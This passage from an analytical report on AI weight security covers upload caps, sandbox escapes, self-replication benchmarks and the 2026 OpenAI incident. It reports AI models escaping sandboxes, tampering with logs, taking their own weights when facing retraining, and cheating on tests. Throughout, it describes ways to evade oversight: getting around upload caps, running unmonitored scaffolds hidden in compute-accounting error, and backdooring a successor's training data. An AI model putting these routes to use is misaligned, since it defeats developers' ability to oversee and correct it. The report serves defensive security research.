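The check also can't detect a model that gives away its weights in its genuine output, because it only detects tampering with that output. This gap matters more for self-exfiltration than for an outside hack. A model normally can't give away its weights this way, but in research that puts the weights in the sandbox, an agent could paste part of the weight file into a prompt and ask the model to repeat it. The answer would pass the check because the model did write it. The method doesn't cover experimental data or trained models that a sandbox sends out either, because no language model wrote them.

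The measurements come from fairly small models running under light traffic. When Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, the answers branched at about 5% of positions, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on their own machine. A busy commercial system may therefore give an attacker more room to hide data. The check also became slightly less effective as prompts grew to 12,000 tokens, and research agents often work with much longer ones.

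### What Anthropic and the SL5 draft do with the idea

Anthropic introduced upload limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The limits restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights, and unusual traffic can trigger a block. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists them among more than 100 new security controls and describes them as "preliminary" and more experimental than the rest.

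Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had taken over much of its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being caught. It did not claim that the first limits were that tight, and it gave no figure for the cap. Setting a limit helped immediately by forcing the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which made suspicious traffic easier to spot. The company also saw the limits as preparation for moving the weights to a network with no outside connection, if that became necessary.

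These protections did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers who targeted Anthropic specifically. Anthropic remains interested in the method, and Keri Warr, a member of its security staff, co-wrote both the verification and the compression studies.

The SL5 draft is stricter. *Prevent Exfiltration* requires hardware to enforce the cap at the edge of each weight enclave. An agent that can edit the configuration might lift a software limit, but changing code can't increase a cable's capacity. Greenblatt proposed a similar design, with cables too slow to carry the weights out in a reasonable time and several independent devices that count the outgoing data. He suggested splitting the light in the fibre-optic cable so that each device gets its own copy of the signal, and making some of the devices by a completely different manufacturing process in case the usual hardware has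 a hidden flaw.

The draft doesn't set a number for the cap either. Developers are to choose one based on the model's size and the attackers they expect. The control explicitly assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and it requires other protections where they aren't.

### Ways around a cap

A cap on outgoing data protects the weights only if they are kept on machines behind it and a thief has to send a large file through it, and either condition can fail.

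Developers often run the same model in several data centres. If ten of them each cap outgoing data at 5.2 GB a day, a thief who has broken into all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in 19 days instead of 193. The developer therefore has to set one total cap across all copies of a model, and lower each site's share whenever it adds a site.

Training one model across several sites is a more serious problem. The sites must regularly send each other adjustments to the model, and a full set of adjustments contains one number for every parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, that is 1 TB, as much as the weights themselves. A cap that allows one such exchange a day therefore also allows the weights to leave in a day. The SL5 draft, under which large transfers go by encrypted drive, may rule out such training for this reason, though Thiergart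 and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning might still work if couriers carried the adjustments once a day. A developer could avoid the problem by training each model in one building, if it can get enough power and chips there.

Backups offer a thief a way around the cap altogether. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup from a poorly guarded storage service. The attacker then needs only the key from the protected machines, and a standard key is 32 bytes long. At 5.2 GB a day, it gets through in less than a thousandth of a second. The developer has to keep such keys in hardware that never releases them, and to apply the same limits to backups as to the machines that run the model. (Algorithmic insights are also far too small for an upload limit to stop.)

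A person can also carry the weights out, since 1 TB fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Greenblatt proposed a windowless building with thick walls and a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and maintenance staff work in groups of five and watch each other. He admitted that a thief might still drill through a wall or hide a small robot in the building during construction. Still, forcing thieves to come in person is a large gain, because it stops hackers abroad and models that have no human accomplice.

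Insiders are harder to guard against because some employees have to move weights for their job. An engineer who copies a new model from the training cluster to the inference servers needs a drive or a connection that can carry the whole file. Somebody also has to be able to raise the cap when traffic grows. Anthropic requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights, and that access expires automatically. Requiring two people is a good defence against a single engineer who is dishonest or whom a model has deceived, but not against two who work together.

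Finally, a cap on outgoing data protects smaller models less. At 5.2 GB a day, a 100 GB model could leave in 19 days and a 20 GB model in less than four, even without compression. Developers also tend to use their smaller models most heavily, so a small model may need a higher cap. Add-on files that adapt a large model to a task are smaller still. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate that a 100 MB file could leave in 2.4 hours on a network that sends out 1 GB a day, although the thief would also need the large model it belongs to. If researchers, quite possibly automated ones, find a way to put today's best abilities into a model a tenth of the size, a cap that now delays theft of the weights by 193 days will delay it by only 19.

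## Do sandboxes hold against models able to do research?

OpenAI's models broke out of their sandboxes several times in 2026. An automated researcher has to install software and run its own programs, so its sandbox must allow much of what an attacker would want to do.

### What models can do in tests

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests leading models on hacking and self-replication. A model self-replicates if it gets a copy of itself running on another machine. This goes further than self-exfiltration, which requires only getting the weights out.

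In 2023 the best models could complete hacking tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience. By 2025 they had started to complete tasks that usually require ten or more years of experience. Over roughly the same period, their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40%, which fits the critics' claim that research skill and hacking skill grow together. In 2026 UK AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks models can finish alone was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

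BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* reports that success on the institute's simplified self-replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025. The institute still thought real-world replication was unlikely.

UK AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, splits self-replication into tasks in four areas: getting resources, copying out the model's weights, setting the model up on new computers, and keeping access to them. The tests run in a sandbox, with simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible. In the third quarter of 2025, UK AISI found that the five best models were good at getting money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access.

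Scores on separate tasks overstate a model's chance of completing the whole job. If a model succeeded 60% of the time in each of the four areas, and the results were independent, it would get through all four in

$$0.6^4 \approx 13\%$$

of attempts. The scoring can also be generous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, but this measure counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts would solve about half of its tasks on that measure:

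$$1 - 0.93^{10} \approx 52\%$$

On a real network, the failed attempts might have set off an alarm.

UK AISI designed the benchmark so that low scores would be reassuring, because a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't replicate. High scores don't prove that a model can replicate, but as scores rise, a developer loses the easiest argument for safety, that its model isn't capable of escaping, and has to rely more on its defences.

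#### Palisade's test of the whole job

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which Ladish directs, tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told an agent on one machine to break into a second and set up a working language model there, along with the program that runs the model as an agent. The second machine ran a web application with one deliberate flaw. An attempt counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

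The Qwen models in the study, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of a Qwen model instead, since they had no access to their own. The table leaves out attempts in which the model refused:

| Model | Attempts | Gained full control of the target | Copied the weights | Got the copy working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
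| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |

Opus 4 already broke into the target every time, so the rise from 6% to 81% in nine months came from later Claude models getting better at moving a very large file and starting a model on an unfamiliar machine. An automated AI researcher has to do this sort of engineering routinely, so a developer can't avoid the ability by training its models only for research.

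GPT-5.4 also reached 33%, up from zero for GPT-5. But it refused 46 of 82 attempts, and counting refusals as failures lowers its rate to 15%. The samples are small enough that, with 36 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's result runs from about 65% to 90%.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four rented machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. It needed only one chip per machine, at a rent of $1 to $2 an hour. Long chains are still unreliable. For the larger Qwen3.5 model, the first copy worked in 19% of attempts, the second in 9% and the third in 6%, and the researchers started each later stage from a copy that already worked. If it had to start from scratch, with one attempt at each stage, it would complete all three in about

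$$0.19 \times 0.09 \times 0.06 \approx 0.1\%$$

of cases.

### Test networks and defended ones

A model that copies itself in Palisade's test might fail against a company that is trying to stop it. Air and colleagues list several ways their test was easy. The targets had no intrusion detection, no limit on repeated requests and no other defensive layers. They also kept login details where real applications rarely do. The test gave the agent a specific machine to attack, one with suitable chips. Outside the test, a model would have to find such a machine, which the researchers think is probably the main obstacle.

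Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He told The Guardian, as reported in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, that the results might look much less frightening in a company with "even a medium level of monitoring". He added that sending 100 GB through a company's network for each newly hacked machine would be very conspicuous.

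Air and colleagues accept that defenders could in principle detect such transfers, but point out that AI companies routinely move large model files internally. This weakens O'Reilly's second objection for AI developers in particular, because an alarm for large files would go off constantly inside a research cluster. The alarm is more useful at the outer boundary, especially with an upload limit, because there are few good reasons to send files that large out.

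A defence that depends on people noticing something and then discussing it would also be too slow. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion.

A later dispute is about much smaller models. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers warned that small models might be months away from copying themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that the researchers ran a small model across 15 inexpensive Android TV boxes in one experiment. Critics replied that the experiments were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere and that none of this amounted to self-replication. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems, and O'Reilly noted that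 malware has copied itself for decades. The warning is relevant to how far a rogue program could spread, but it is weak evidence about AI companies' sandboxes, because a model that fits on a TV box would be a poor researcher.

#### Whether models try

All these tests measure ability, since somebody told the model what to do. According to Air and colleagues, UK AISI has seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its evaluations. Other researchers have provoked attempts. In one experiment, over half of the models tried to replicate when put under operational pressure and given access to a cluster of machines. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then took its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control.

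Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a 2025 study that argued that the ability to copy itself doesn't make a model dangerous, and that its objectives and its access to tools and networks matter far more. This is a reason to measure more than ability, but ability still matters because a developer controls its model's access only as long as the sandbox works.

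Developers now give self-replication less weight in their own rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic removed it from the capabilities that trigger ASL-3 protections, while OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases. Both companies made these changes as measured ability rose.

### What July 2026 showed about the weights

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation left their sandbox, reached outside systems and gained administrator access to an internal research cluster. Nobody had built these networks to be easy targets, so the "soft jelly" objection doesn't apply. The models were trying to solve the problems in a hacking test and hadn't been told to escape. Evidently a model can leave its sandbox to complete a task, without planning to get free.

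O'Reilly's point about monitoring is only partly right. OpenAI had monitoring that worked at least some of the time, but the company failed to act on the evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI says its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

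None of this establishes whether a copy of the weights got out. People who thought that very unlikely pointed out that the weights are on inference servers separate from the sandbox, which OpenAI has a strong financial reason to guard. They also expected a model moving through the company's own network to set off more alarms than one attacking somebody else. On this view, a sandbox escape hardly changes the chance that a copy of the weights got out.

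Others replied that the company should have to prove that no theft had occurred. They pointed out that OpenAI had taken days to discover the escape, so its failure to notice a theft would not be very reassuring. In other dangerous industries, a company has to show that a disaster has not happened or will not happen, and showing that one is unlikely is not enough. Some also doubted that logs would settle the question if agents could have altered them.

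OpenAI later said in its technical report that it had locked down the weights of the main model's family by 23 July, then moved them to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and begun changing the encryption keys. It also said that models sometimes tried to tamper with their message logs, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

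These steps would make a later theft harder, but they don't rule out an earlier one. In its 26 August summary, OpenAI said that the events had not affected customer data or how its products worked, but it did not say whether any weights had left its systems.

The outside review could not fill this gap. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents got administrator access to the research cluster after that period, on 19 July. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings, but an outsider can't tell from this what CrowdStrike would have concluded about the weights.

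ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the CEO, Clement Delangue, asked for the details of the hack so that others could study them. Full records might help outsiders judge whether sandboxes hold against models able to do research, if the records covered the machines that held the weights.

The argument from separate servers is probably right for OpenAI's released models, but it is less convincing for the internal research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had copies of that model's weights in research locations. On 29 July, six days after the lockdown, it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still running. This suggests that OpenAI didn't have a complete list of its copies, and without one it would have difficulty proving that none was missing.

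Axios reports that the agents could also read 956 stored secrets that might have given access to other systems, including credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring. To rule out theft of the weights, an investigator would want to know which of these secrets gave access to stored weights and whether anyone had used them. The investigator would also need traffic records from every machine that held a copy, kept where the agents couldn't change them. If those machines sent out less data than the size of the smallest usable copy, no full copy left over the network.

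Theft of the weights therefore seems unlikely, but no one has publicly ruled it out. This matters for a capability limit because a developer that accepts at most a 1% chance of loss a year can't rely on an architecture that makes loss "unlikely" unless the developer can also check, after a breach, that the architecture worked.

### How OpenAI rebuilt its sandboxes

The redesign starts from the assumption that a model may take over any single sandbox, service or machine, possibly through an unknown flaw. OpenAI wants to contain each such failure, so that even a model that controlled an entire cluster would have few or no ways out of it.

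The first change is to run high-risk or untrusted code in its own virtual machine, which OpenAI now requires. Ordinary containers, a lighter form of isolation, share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core can expose the host and everything else on it. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which puts another barrier between the code and the host.

OpenAI also restricts network access in two places, at the sandbox and around the whole cluster. The cluster restriction should hold even if the sandbox restriction fails. Neither helps much if a model can switch it off, so further controls are meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own limits or creating new connections.

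The services that many sandboxes share may be the hardest part to secure. A sandbox without an internet connection is not isolated if it can use a service that has one. OpenAI removed its internal package service, which supplied software to the sandboxes, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the other shared services. It no longer allows high-risk workloads any direct or indirect route to the internet. They can use, at most, a service that provides saved copies of web pages, and only when a workflow needs it.

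OpenAI monitors the remaining connections for intrusions and unusual volumes of data, and is adding decoys that should attract a misbehaving agent. It is also building tools to let staff stop a whole class of evaluations at once, which would have been useful on 27 June.

Finally, OpenAI is using its own models to attack its research environments, and wants to do so continuously. This is the best answer so far to the objection that containment falls behind as models improve. A developer can test a sandbox with the same model it intends to put inside, so the tests get stronger as the models do. Continuous testing matters because networks change constantly, and an edit that looks harmless can open a gap in an environment that passed its tests a week earlier.

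But testing can miss flaws. Suppose an environment has ten of them, any of which would let a model out, and a round of testing finds each one with a 90% chance. The chance that it finds all ten is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

A second, equally good round that doesn't share the first one's blind spots would leave each flaw only a 1% chance of surviving. The chance of finding all ten would then be

$$0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$$

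If the same model does both rounds, it will probably miss some of the same flaws each time, so the real gain will be smaller. A misaligned model might also find a flaw and not report it.

On the evidence so far, sandboxes have not kept pace with the models inside them. The September incident came after a summer of this work, and OpenAI's own testing found more ways out only after the incident. But the repairs are recent, and September's failures don't show how an environment would perform after many more rounds of testing.

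Developers can also reduce escapes by changing the instructions and agent program a model runs with. In its tests after the incident, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding infrastructure if it ran them with ChatGPT's standard instructions and agent program. This simple measure probably works because these models were overreaching to finish a task, and now they had clearer instructions about where to stop. It wouldn't give a model that had set out to escape any reason to obey.

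### What research loses without the internet

Before July, OpenAI let some of the agents in its sandboxes browse the web or install software within limits. The company says this balanced security and usefulness, given what it knew then about the threat.

How much a project loses under tighter rules depends on whether somebody can collect everything it needs beforehand. A rough division would be:

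| Research task | What it needs from outside | Can it run without the internet? |
|---|---|---|
| Training small models on a fixed dataset | The data and standard software, once | Yes |
| Finding a fault in the company's own training code | Nothing | Yes |
| Studying a model's internals | Nothing, though it may need the weights | Yes |
| Reproducing a newly published result | The paper, its code and perhaps new packages | Yes, after somebody has brought in checked copies |
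| Reviewing recent research | Papers that appear every day | Partly, from a saved collection that soon goes out of date |
| Training a model to use websites | Live websites | Partly, with imitation sites |

Much of the core work is in the first three rows. For example, the experiment on reordering training data needs no connection once its data and software are in place. The same is true of many other safety experiments, including most work on a model's internals. A strict sandbox therefore need not stop the research that Carlsmith most wants from AI labour.

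The biggest everyday nuisance of a closed sandbox is getting software packages. A programmer can usually install a small library in seconds, but an agent in the sandbox has to do without it, write its own version or ask for it. The developer can keep an internal collection of approved packages, but must make sure that agents can't use it to get out of the sandbox. The safest option is probably to put a fixed copy of the collection in each sandbox and replace it from time to time. Agents would then have to work with slightly old software, and the copies would take up more storage than a shared service.

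The delay can be large for some projects even if few tasks need anything new. Suppose an average experiment takes 4 hours, and one in ten has to wait a day for somebody to check a new package or dataset. The average time becomes

$$4 + 0.1 \times 24 = 6.4\ \text{hours}$$

which is 60% longer. If each experiment depends on the last, the whole project takes 60% longer as well. If there is other work to do, the agent can take up another task while it waits, and the company loses much less. (These numbers are invented.)

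Cutting off access can also make a sandbox less safe if the developer leaves the tasks unchanged. In May, OpenAI accidentally gave agents at least two training tasks that depended on files they could not reach. In both cases, the agents started looking for a way around the restriction.

The July evaluation followed the same pattern on a larger scale. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 problems, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed with one another without permission came from those 198. An unsolved problem was therefore

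$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked.

A developer can check that an ordinary training task comes with all the files it needs, and OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely. Research is harder to make safe in this way. An automated researcher will spend long periods on questions that may have no answer, and nobody can remove the impossible ones without already knowing the results.

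## What can go wrong while the weights stay inside?

An automated researcher can misuse its developer's chips, code and training data without leaving the developer's network or sending anything out. People can also obtain the developer's research methods, or reproduce much of a model's ability, without accessing the weight file. If one of these dangers becomes unacceptable to the developer at a lower capability than escape or theft does, it sets the capability limit, and better protection of the weights won't raise that limit.

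### Working unsupervised on the developer's own machines

An internal rogue deployment, in which a model runs on its developer's own computers without authorisation, is probably easier than an escape. An escaping model has to move its weights out and find hardware that can run them. If the model stays, its weights are already next to suitable chips and the developer pays for them, so it needs only some unsupervised computing power.

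Starting an unmonitored agent can look like ordinary work. Suppose an agent has permission to run experiments that query the company's best model. It writes a script that sends the model a prompt, carries out the commands in the reply and sends back the results. This script is a second scaffold, and if the company's monitors watch only the official one, the new agent runs unsupervised. An agent that has the weights in its sandbox because it is studying the model's internals could start a copy there without leaving any entry in the inference server's logs. An agent that maintains the monitoring software could make that software skip certain jobs.

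A large company might not notice the extra computing. If the developer in the earlier example, which ran 30,000 agents, kept records of computing use that were wrong by 1%, 300 more agents could run within that error. At 50 tokens a second each, they would write about 1.3 billion tokens a day. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that their internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concludes that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

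People can misuse the machines too. A spy with an engineer's login could query a model that the company has never released. If the spy asks for a weapon design or a way into another company's network, the answer may be only a few pages long, too short for an upload limit to stop.

Weight security doesn't prevent any of this, but it limits the damage. As long as no copy of the weights is outside the developer's systems, the developer can shut down any rogue deployment it finds, which was Leike's reason for caring where a model runs. Guarding the weights therefore reduces expected harm even if a rogue deployment is as likely as before, which matters to a developer that states its risk tolerance in those terms.

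Some of the SL5 draft's measures work more directly. The chips in a weight enclave run only signed code, so an agent can't start its own program there. Thiergart and colleagues also want protection against "composition attacks", in which someone combines individually approved operations to commit a theft. But an approved inference program will answer any request that reaches it through the approved interface, including one from a rogue scaffold. The draft also lets lower-risk models run outside the enclaves, and these models can still be capable enough to cause trouble.

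The developer needs to match every request and job to an approved task and a responsible person, and keep those records where agents can't edit them. It also needs a complete list of what is running, which OpenAI seems to have lacked in July 2026.

### Sabotage of research and of the next model

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which means that only the right people can read the data, from integrity, which means that nobody has wrongly changed it. Weight theft is a failure of confidentiality, but a developer whose weights stay secret can still suffer sabotage, which is a failure of integrity.

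A model could sabotage research by hiding a mistake in an experiment, reporting a result it didn't get or putting less effort into some topics than others. It could do more lasting harm by tampering with its successor. Automated researchers may prepare the training data, write the training code and run the tests that decide whether the new model is safe. One of them could add examples that teach the successor a hidden habit, such as approving any code that carries a certain mark, and leave such code out of the tests. The developer would then carefully guard weights that had been faulty since training.

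Sabotage is harder to catch by sampling than theft is. A thief who hides the weights in messages has to tamper with a great many of them, but a saboteur may need only one change. Suppose agents submit 10,000 changes to the company's code each day, staff check 200 of them at random, and a checker recognises a well-disguised flaw half the time. The chance of catching a single bad change is

$$\frac{200}{10{,}000} \times 0.5 = 1\%$$

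The developer can improve on this by reading every change to the training data, the safety tests and the monitors, and sampling only the rest. That works if those changes are few. (The numbers are invented, and so is the assumption that a flaw in the rest of the code does little harm.)

#### What the SL5 draft covers

Thiergart and colleagues name integrity as an objective alongside confidentiality and availability, and count a model's inputs among the assets to protect because an attacker could use them to plant a backdoor. When automatic screening of outside data flags something or gives an unclear result, people review all such cases or a sample large enough to show whether the detectors work. The developer keeps examples of the attacks it finds and records which detector version checked each dataset, so that it can rescan old data when detection improves.

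The screening covers code as well as text, including code written to fool an AI reviewer. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that somebody might attack a company's software and its training data together, so that each attack makes the other worse. The chips inside the enclaves must repeatedly produce evidence that they are running approved code, and any changes to the logs must be detectable.

These measures mainly guard against outsiders who insert something harmful and people who change code after its approval. They do much less to guard against a model that is already inside and writes the code itself. The screening applies to external data, but an automated researcher may generate much of the next model's training data. A signature proves that somebody approved a program and that nobody has changed it since, but the approver may have missed a flaw.

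Experiments are a larger gap, because the draft lets agents run unreviewed code in sandboxes. A sandbox restricts what the code can reach, but an agent can still sabotage an experiment to produce a false result. If the company acts on that result, the sabotage has effects outside the sandbox.

Thiergart and colleagues leave measures against misaligned models to later versions of their draft. They also let a developer choose among the building rules depending on whether it wants to stop only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, misbehaving models and the theft of methods. Two companies could therefore both follow the draft and have quite different protection against sabotage.

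#### How much sabotage matters

If an agent claims that a new method trains a model in half the time, the company can check this fairly easily by running the method again and timing it. A claim that a model has no hidden goals is much harder to check, because the agent may have sabotaged the test. Sabotage therefore threatens safety research more than research that makes models more capable.

Sabotage can also undo weight security. If automated researchers write the program that counts outgoing data, one hidden flaw in it might let a later model copy itself out. A hardware cap on outgoing data would still hold, but most other defences depend on how well people review the code they run on.

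None of the 2026 incidents shows a model deliberately corrupting research for a long-term purpose. But some of the agents' overreach already damages research, because when an agent cheats on a test, its developer gets an inaccurate measure of what it can do.

### Losing the methods

A developer can also lose its algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how to protect these insights in the July 2026 RAND report. The insights include new designs and ways of curating data for the main training run, techniques that improve a model after that run, and methods that make a finished model run better or more cheaply.

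These methods are worth a lot. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models fell by half about every eight months. On that trend, a rival two years behind that obtained every method it lacked would need only an eighth as much computing to train an equally good model:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{24/8} = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains from then on, while a stolen weight file provides only one working model. However, only a thief with enough chips, data and skilled staff can use the method.

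#### A few kilobytes against a terabyte

Some methods take tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few lines or a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism, the idea behind most modern language models, which someone could leak through an overheard phone call.

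Take a finding that fills two pages, or about 4 kilobytes. A terabyte of weights is 250 million times larger. Under the cap of 5.2 GB a day from the earlier example, the weights need 193 days to leave and the finding needs less than a tenth of a second. To hold the finding back for 193 days, the developer would have to cut the cap to

$$\frac{4{,}000\ \text{bytes}}{193\ \text{days}} \approx 21\ \text{bytes a day}$$

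which is about four words.

#### Forty-four ways to an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts, ten at a workshop in May 2025 and ten who contributed separately. They list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Six are new: drawing an insight out of an employee in conversation, approaching former employees, reading a screen over somebody's shoulder, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals insights. Most of these six work because a person can say or see an insight.

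The experts thought even amateurs could feasibly carry out several kinds of attack, such as those using exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former staff. They gave the highest priority to human intelligence, which ranges from bribing employees to listening to one who talks too freely at a conference. Technical controls alone do little to prevent either.

The report matches five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to the same five classes of attacker. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the first two levels mostly extend ordinary good practice. At ISL3, the company formally classifies its insights, segments its network and runs a programme against insider threats. ISL4 and ISL5 may require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. A company might need government help with some of these measures.

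Compartments matter more at each level from ISL2 upwards, so that fewer people and machines hold a complete insight. Developers protect weights in the opposite way, by keeping the copies in a few well-guarded places. A developer can't do that with what its researchers know, so it has to keep each of them from knowing everything.

The levels add to weight security rather than replace it, partly because someone with a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it. But a company might protect its weights at SL4 and its insights only at ISL2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

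#### Why automated researchers add to the problem

The number of insights a company has to protect at any time is roughly the rate at which it finds them multiplied by how long each stays valuable. If human researchers find ten important insights a month and each is worth protecting for a year, the company has 120 to protect. If automated researchers find 100 a month, it has 1,200. With a 1% yearly chance of losing each, the company would expect to lose about 12 a year instead of about one.

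Faster research may also make findings go out of date sooner. If findings stayed valuable for a tenth as long, the company would again have 120 to guard at a time. But a method the company has replaced may still be valuable to a rival two years behind, so the number of findings to guard probably grows.

Automated researchers also write more down than people do. A person may keep a promising idea in their head for weeks, while an agent's scaffold records the whole task, including the failures, and other agents may read the record. Compartments also make a coding assistant less useful, because it works best when it can search all of a company's code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with such broad access may pass information to employees who aren't allowed to see it.

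Using agents for research also has some security benefits. An agent doesn't change jobs, and nobody can bribe it with money or meet it at a conference. If agents made most of the findings and few people read them, several of the ways that people leak findings would matter less. But the company would depend more on controlling who can question its agents, and its researchers would understand less of the work, which would make sabotage harder to spot.

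A developer can almost ignore leaked insights when setting its capability limit if its risk tolerance covers only disasters caused by its own models. It can't ignore them if it relies on a lead over less careful rivals, because leaked insights can shrink that lead even when the weights are perfectly secure.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers use it legitimately to make versions of their own models that are smaller and cheaper to run. A rival can use it to copy some of a model's ability without access to the weights.

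In a joint warning on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. MeriTalk reports that the targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

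CyberScoop describes how the companies allegedly spread their requests over different accounts and platforms, which can make each account's use look ordinary. In figures from February quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 per account, which a busy customer could easily make.

If each answer had 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, the 16 million answers would total about 64 GB of text. That is about a sixteenth the size of a terabyte of weights and a small part of what a popular service sends out in a day, so an upload limit on such a service can't stop distillation. Checking the text wouldn't help either, because each answer is ordinary model output. The developer has to recognise the customers who are distilling the model.

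Distilled copies are probably worse than the originals. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in April that foreign companies can't reproduce a model's full capabilities through distillation (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). He also argued that the copies may fall behind as American companies get better at detecting distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). His first claim is plausible for automated research in particular, since a copy learns from the original's answers to the questions somebody thought to ask, and a research project that takes days yields few examples.

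A model used only inside its developer's company is much less exposed. A rival can't open an account to use it, so the rival would need an insider or a break-in to get any of its answers. Those answers would be stored text, which the developer can guard much as it guards other files.

That text needs guarding because automated researchers produce a great deal of it, and it may include the reasoning behind each answer, which is better training material than the answer alone. At 5.2 GB a day, 64 GB of it could leave in 12 days, while the weights would take 193. Thiergart and colleagues list outputs among the assets to protect for this reason. A developer that guards only the machines holding the weights would leave the agents' records exposed on the scaffold servers.

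The advantage also ends when the developer releases the model or a smaller one trained on its answers. Distillation is therefore mostly a reason to be careful about releases, and it has little effect on how capable a model the developer can safely run internally.

### When better weight security changes nothing

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each kind of measure helps against each danger, assuming the developer carries it out well.

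| Danger | Upload limit | Signed code and two-person approval around the weights | Sandbox without internet | Vetting and compartments for staff | Monitoring of agents and computing use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Much, unless the thief comes in person | Much | Little | Much | Some |
| Self-exfiltration | Much | Much | Some | Little | Some |
| Internal rogue deployment | None | Some | Some | Little | Much |
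| Sabotage of research or a successor | None | Some | Little | Little, except against human saboteurs | Some |
| Loss of algorithmic insights | Almost none | Little | Some | Much | Some |
| Distillation of an internal model | Little | Little | Some | Some | Some |

Upload limits work very well against the two dangers that involve moving the weight file, but they do almost nothing about the others. No measure in the table does much against sabotage by a model.

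With these dangers included, the capability limit is the lowest of at least four limits:

$$C_{\text{limit}} = \min(C_{\text{escape}},\ C_{\text{theft}},\ C_{\text{rogue}},\ C_{\text{sabotage}})$$

Better weight security mainly raises the first two. In the earlier illustration, with a 2% tolerance for each danger and chances that double every 4 months, a tenfold improvement against both theft and escape moved the limit from 4 months beyond today's model to about 17. Now add sabotage, and leave rogue deployment aside:

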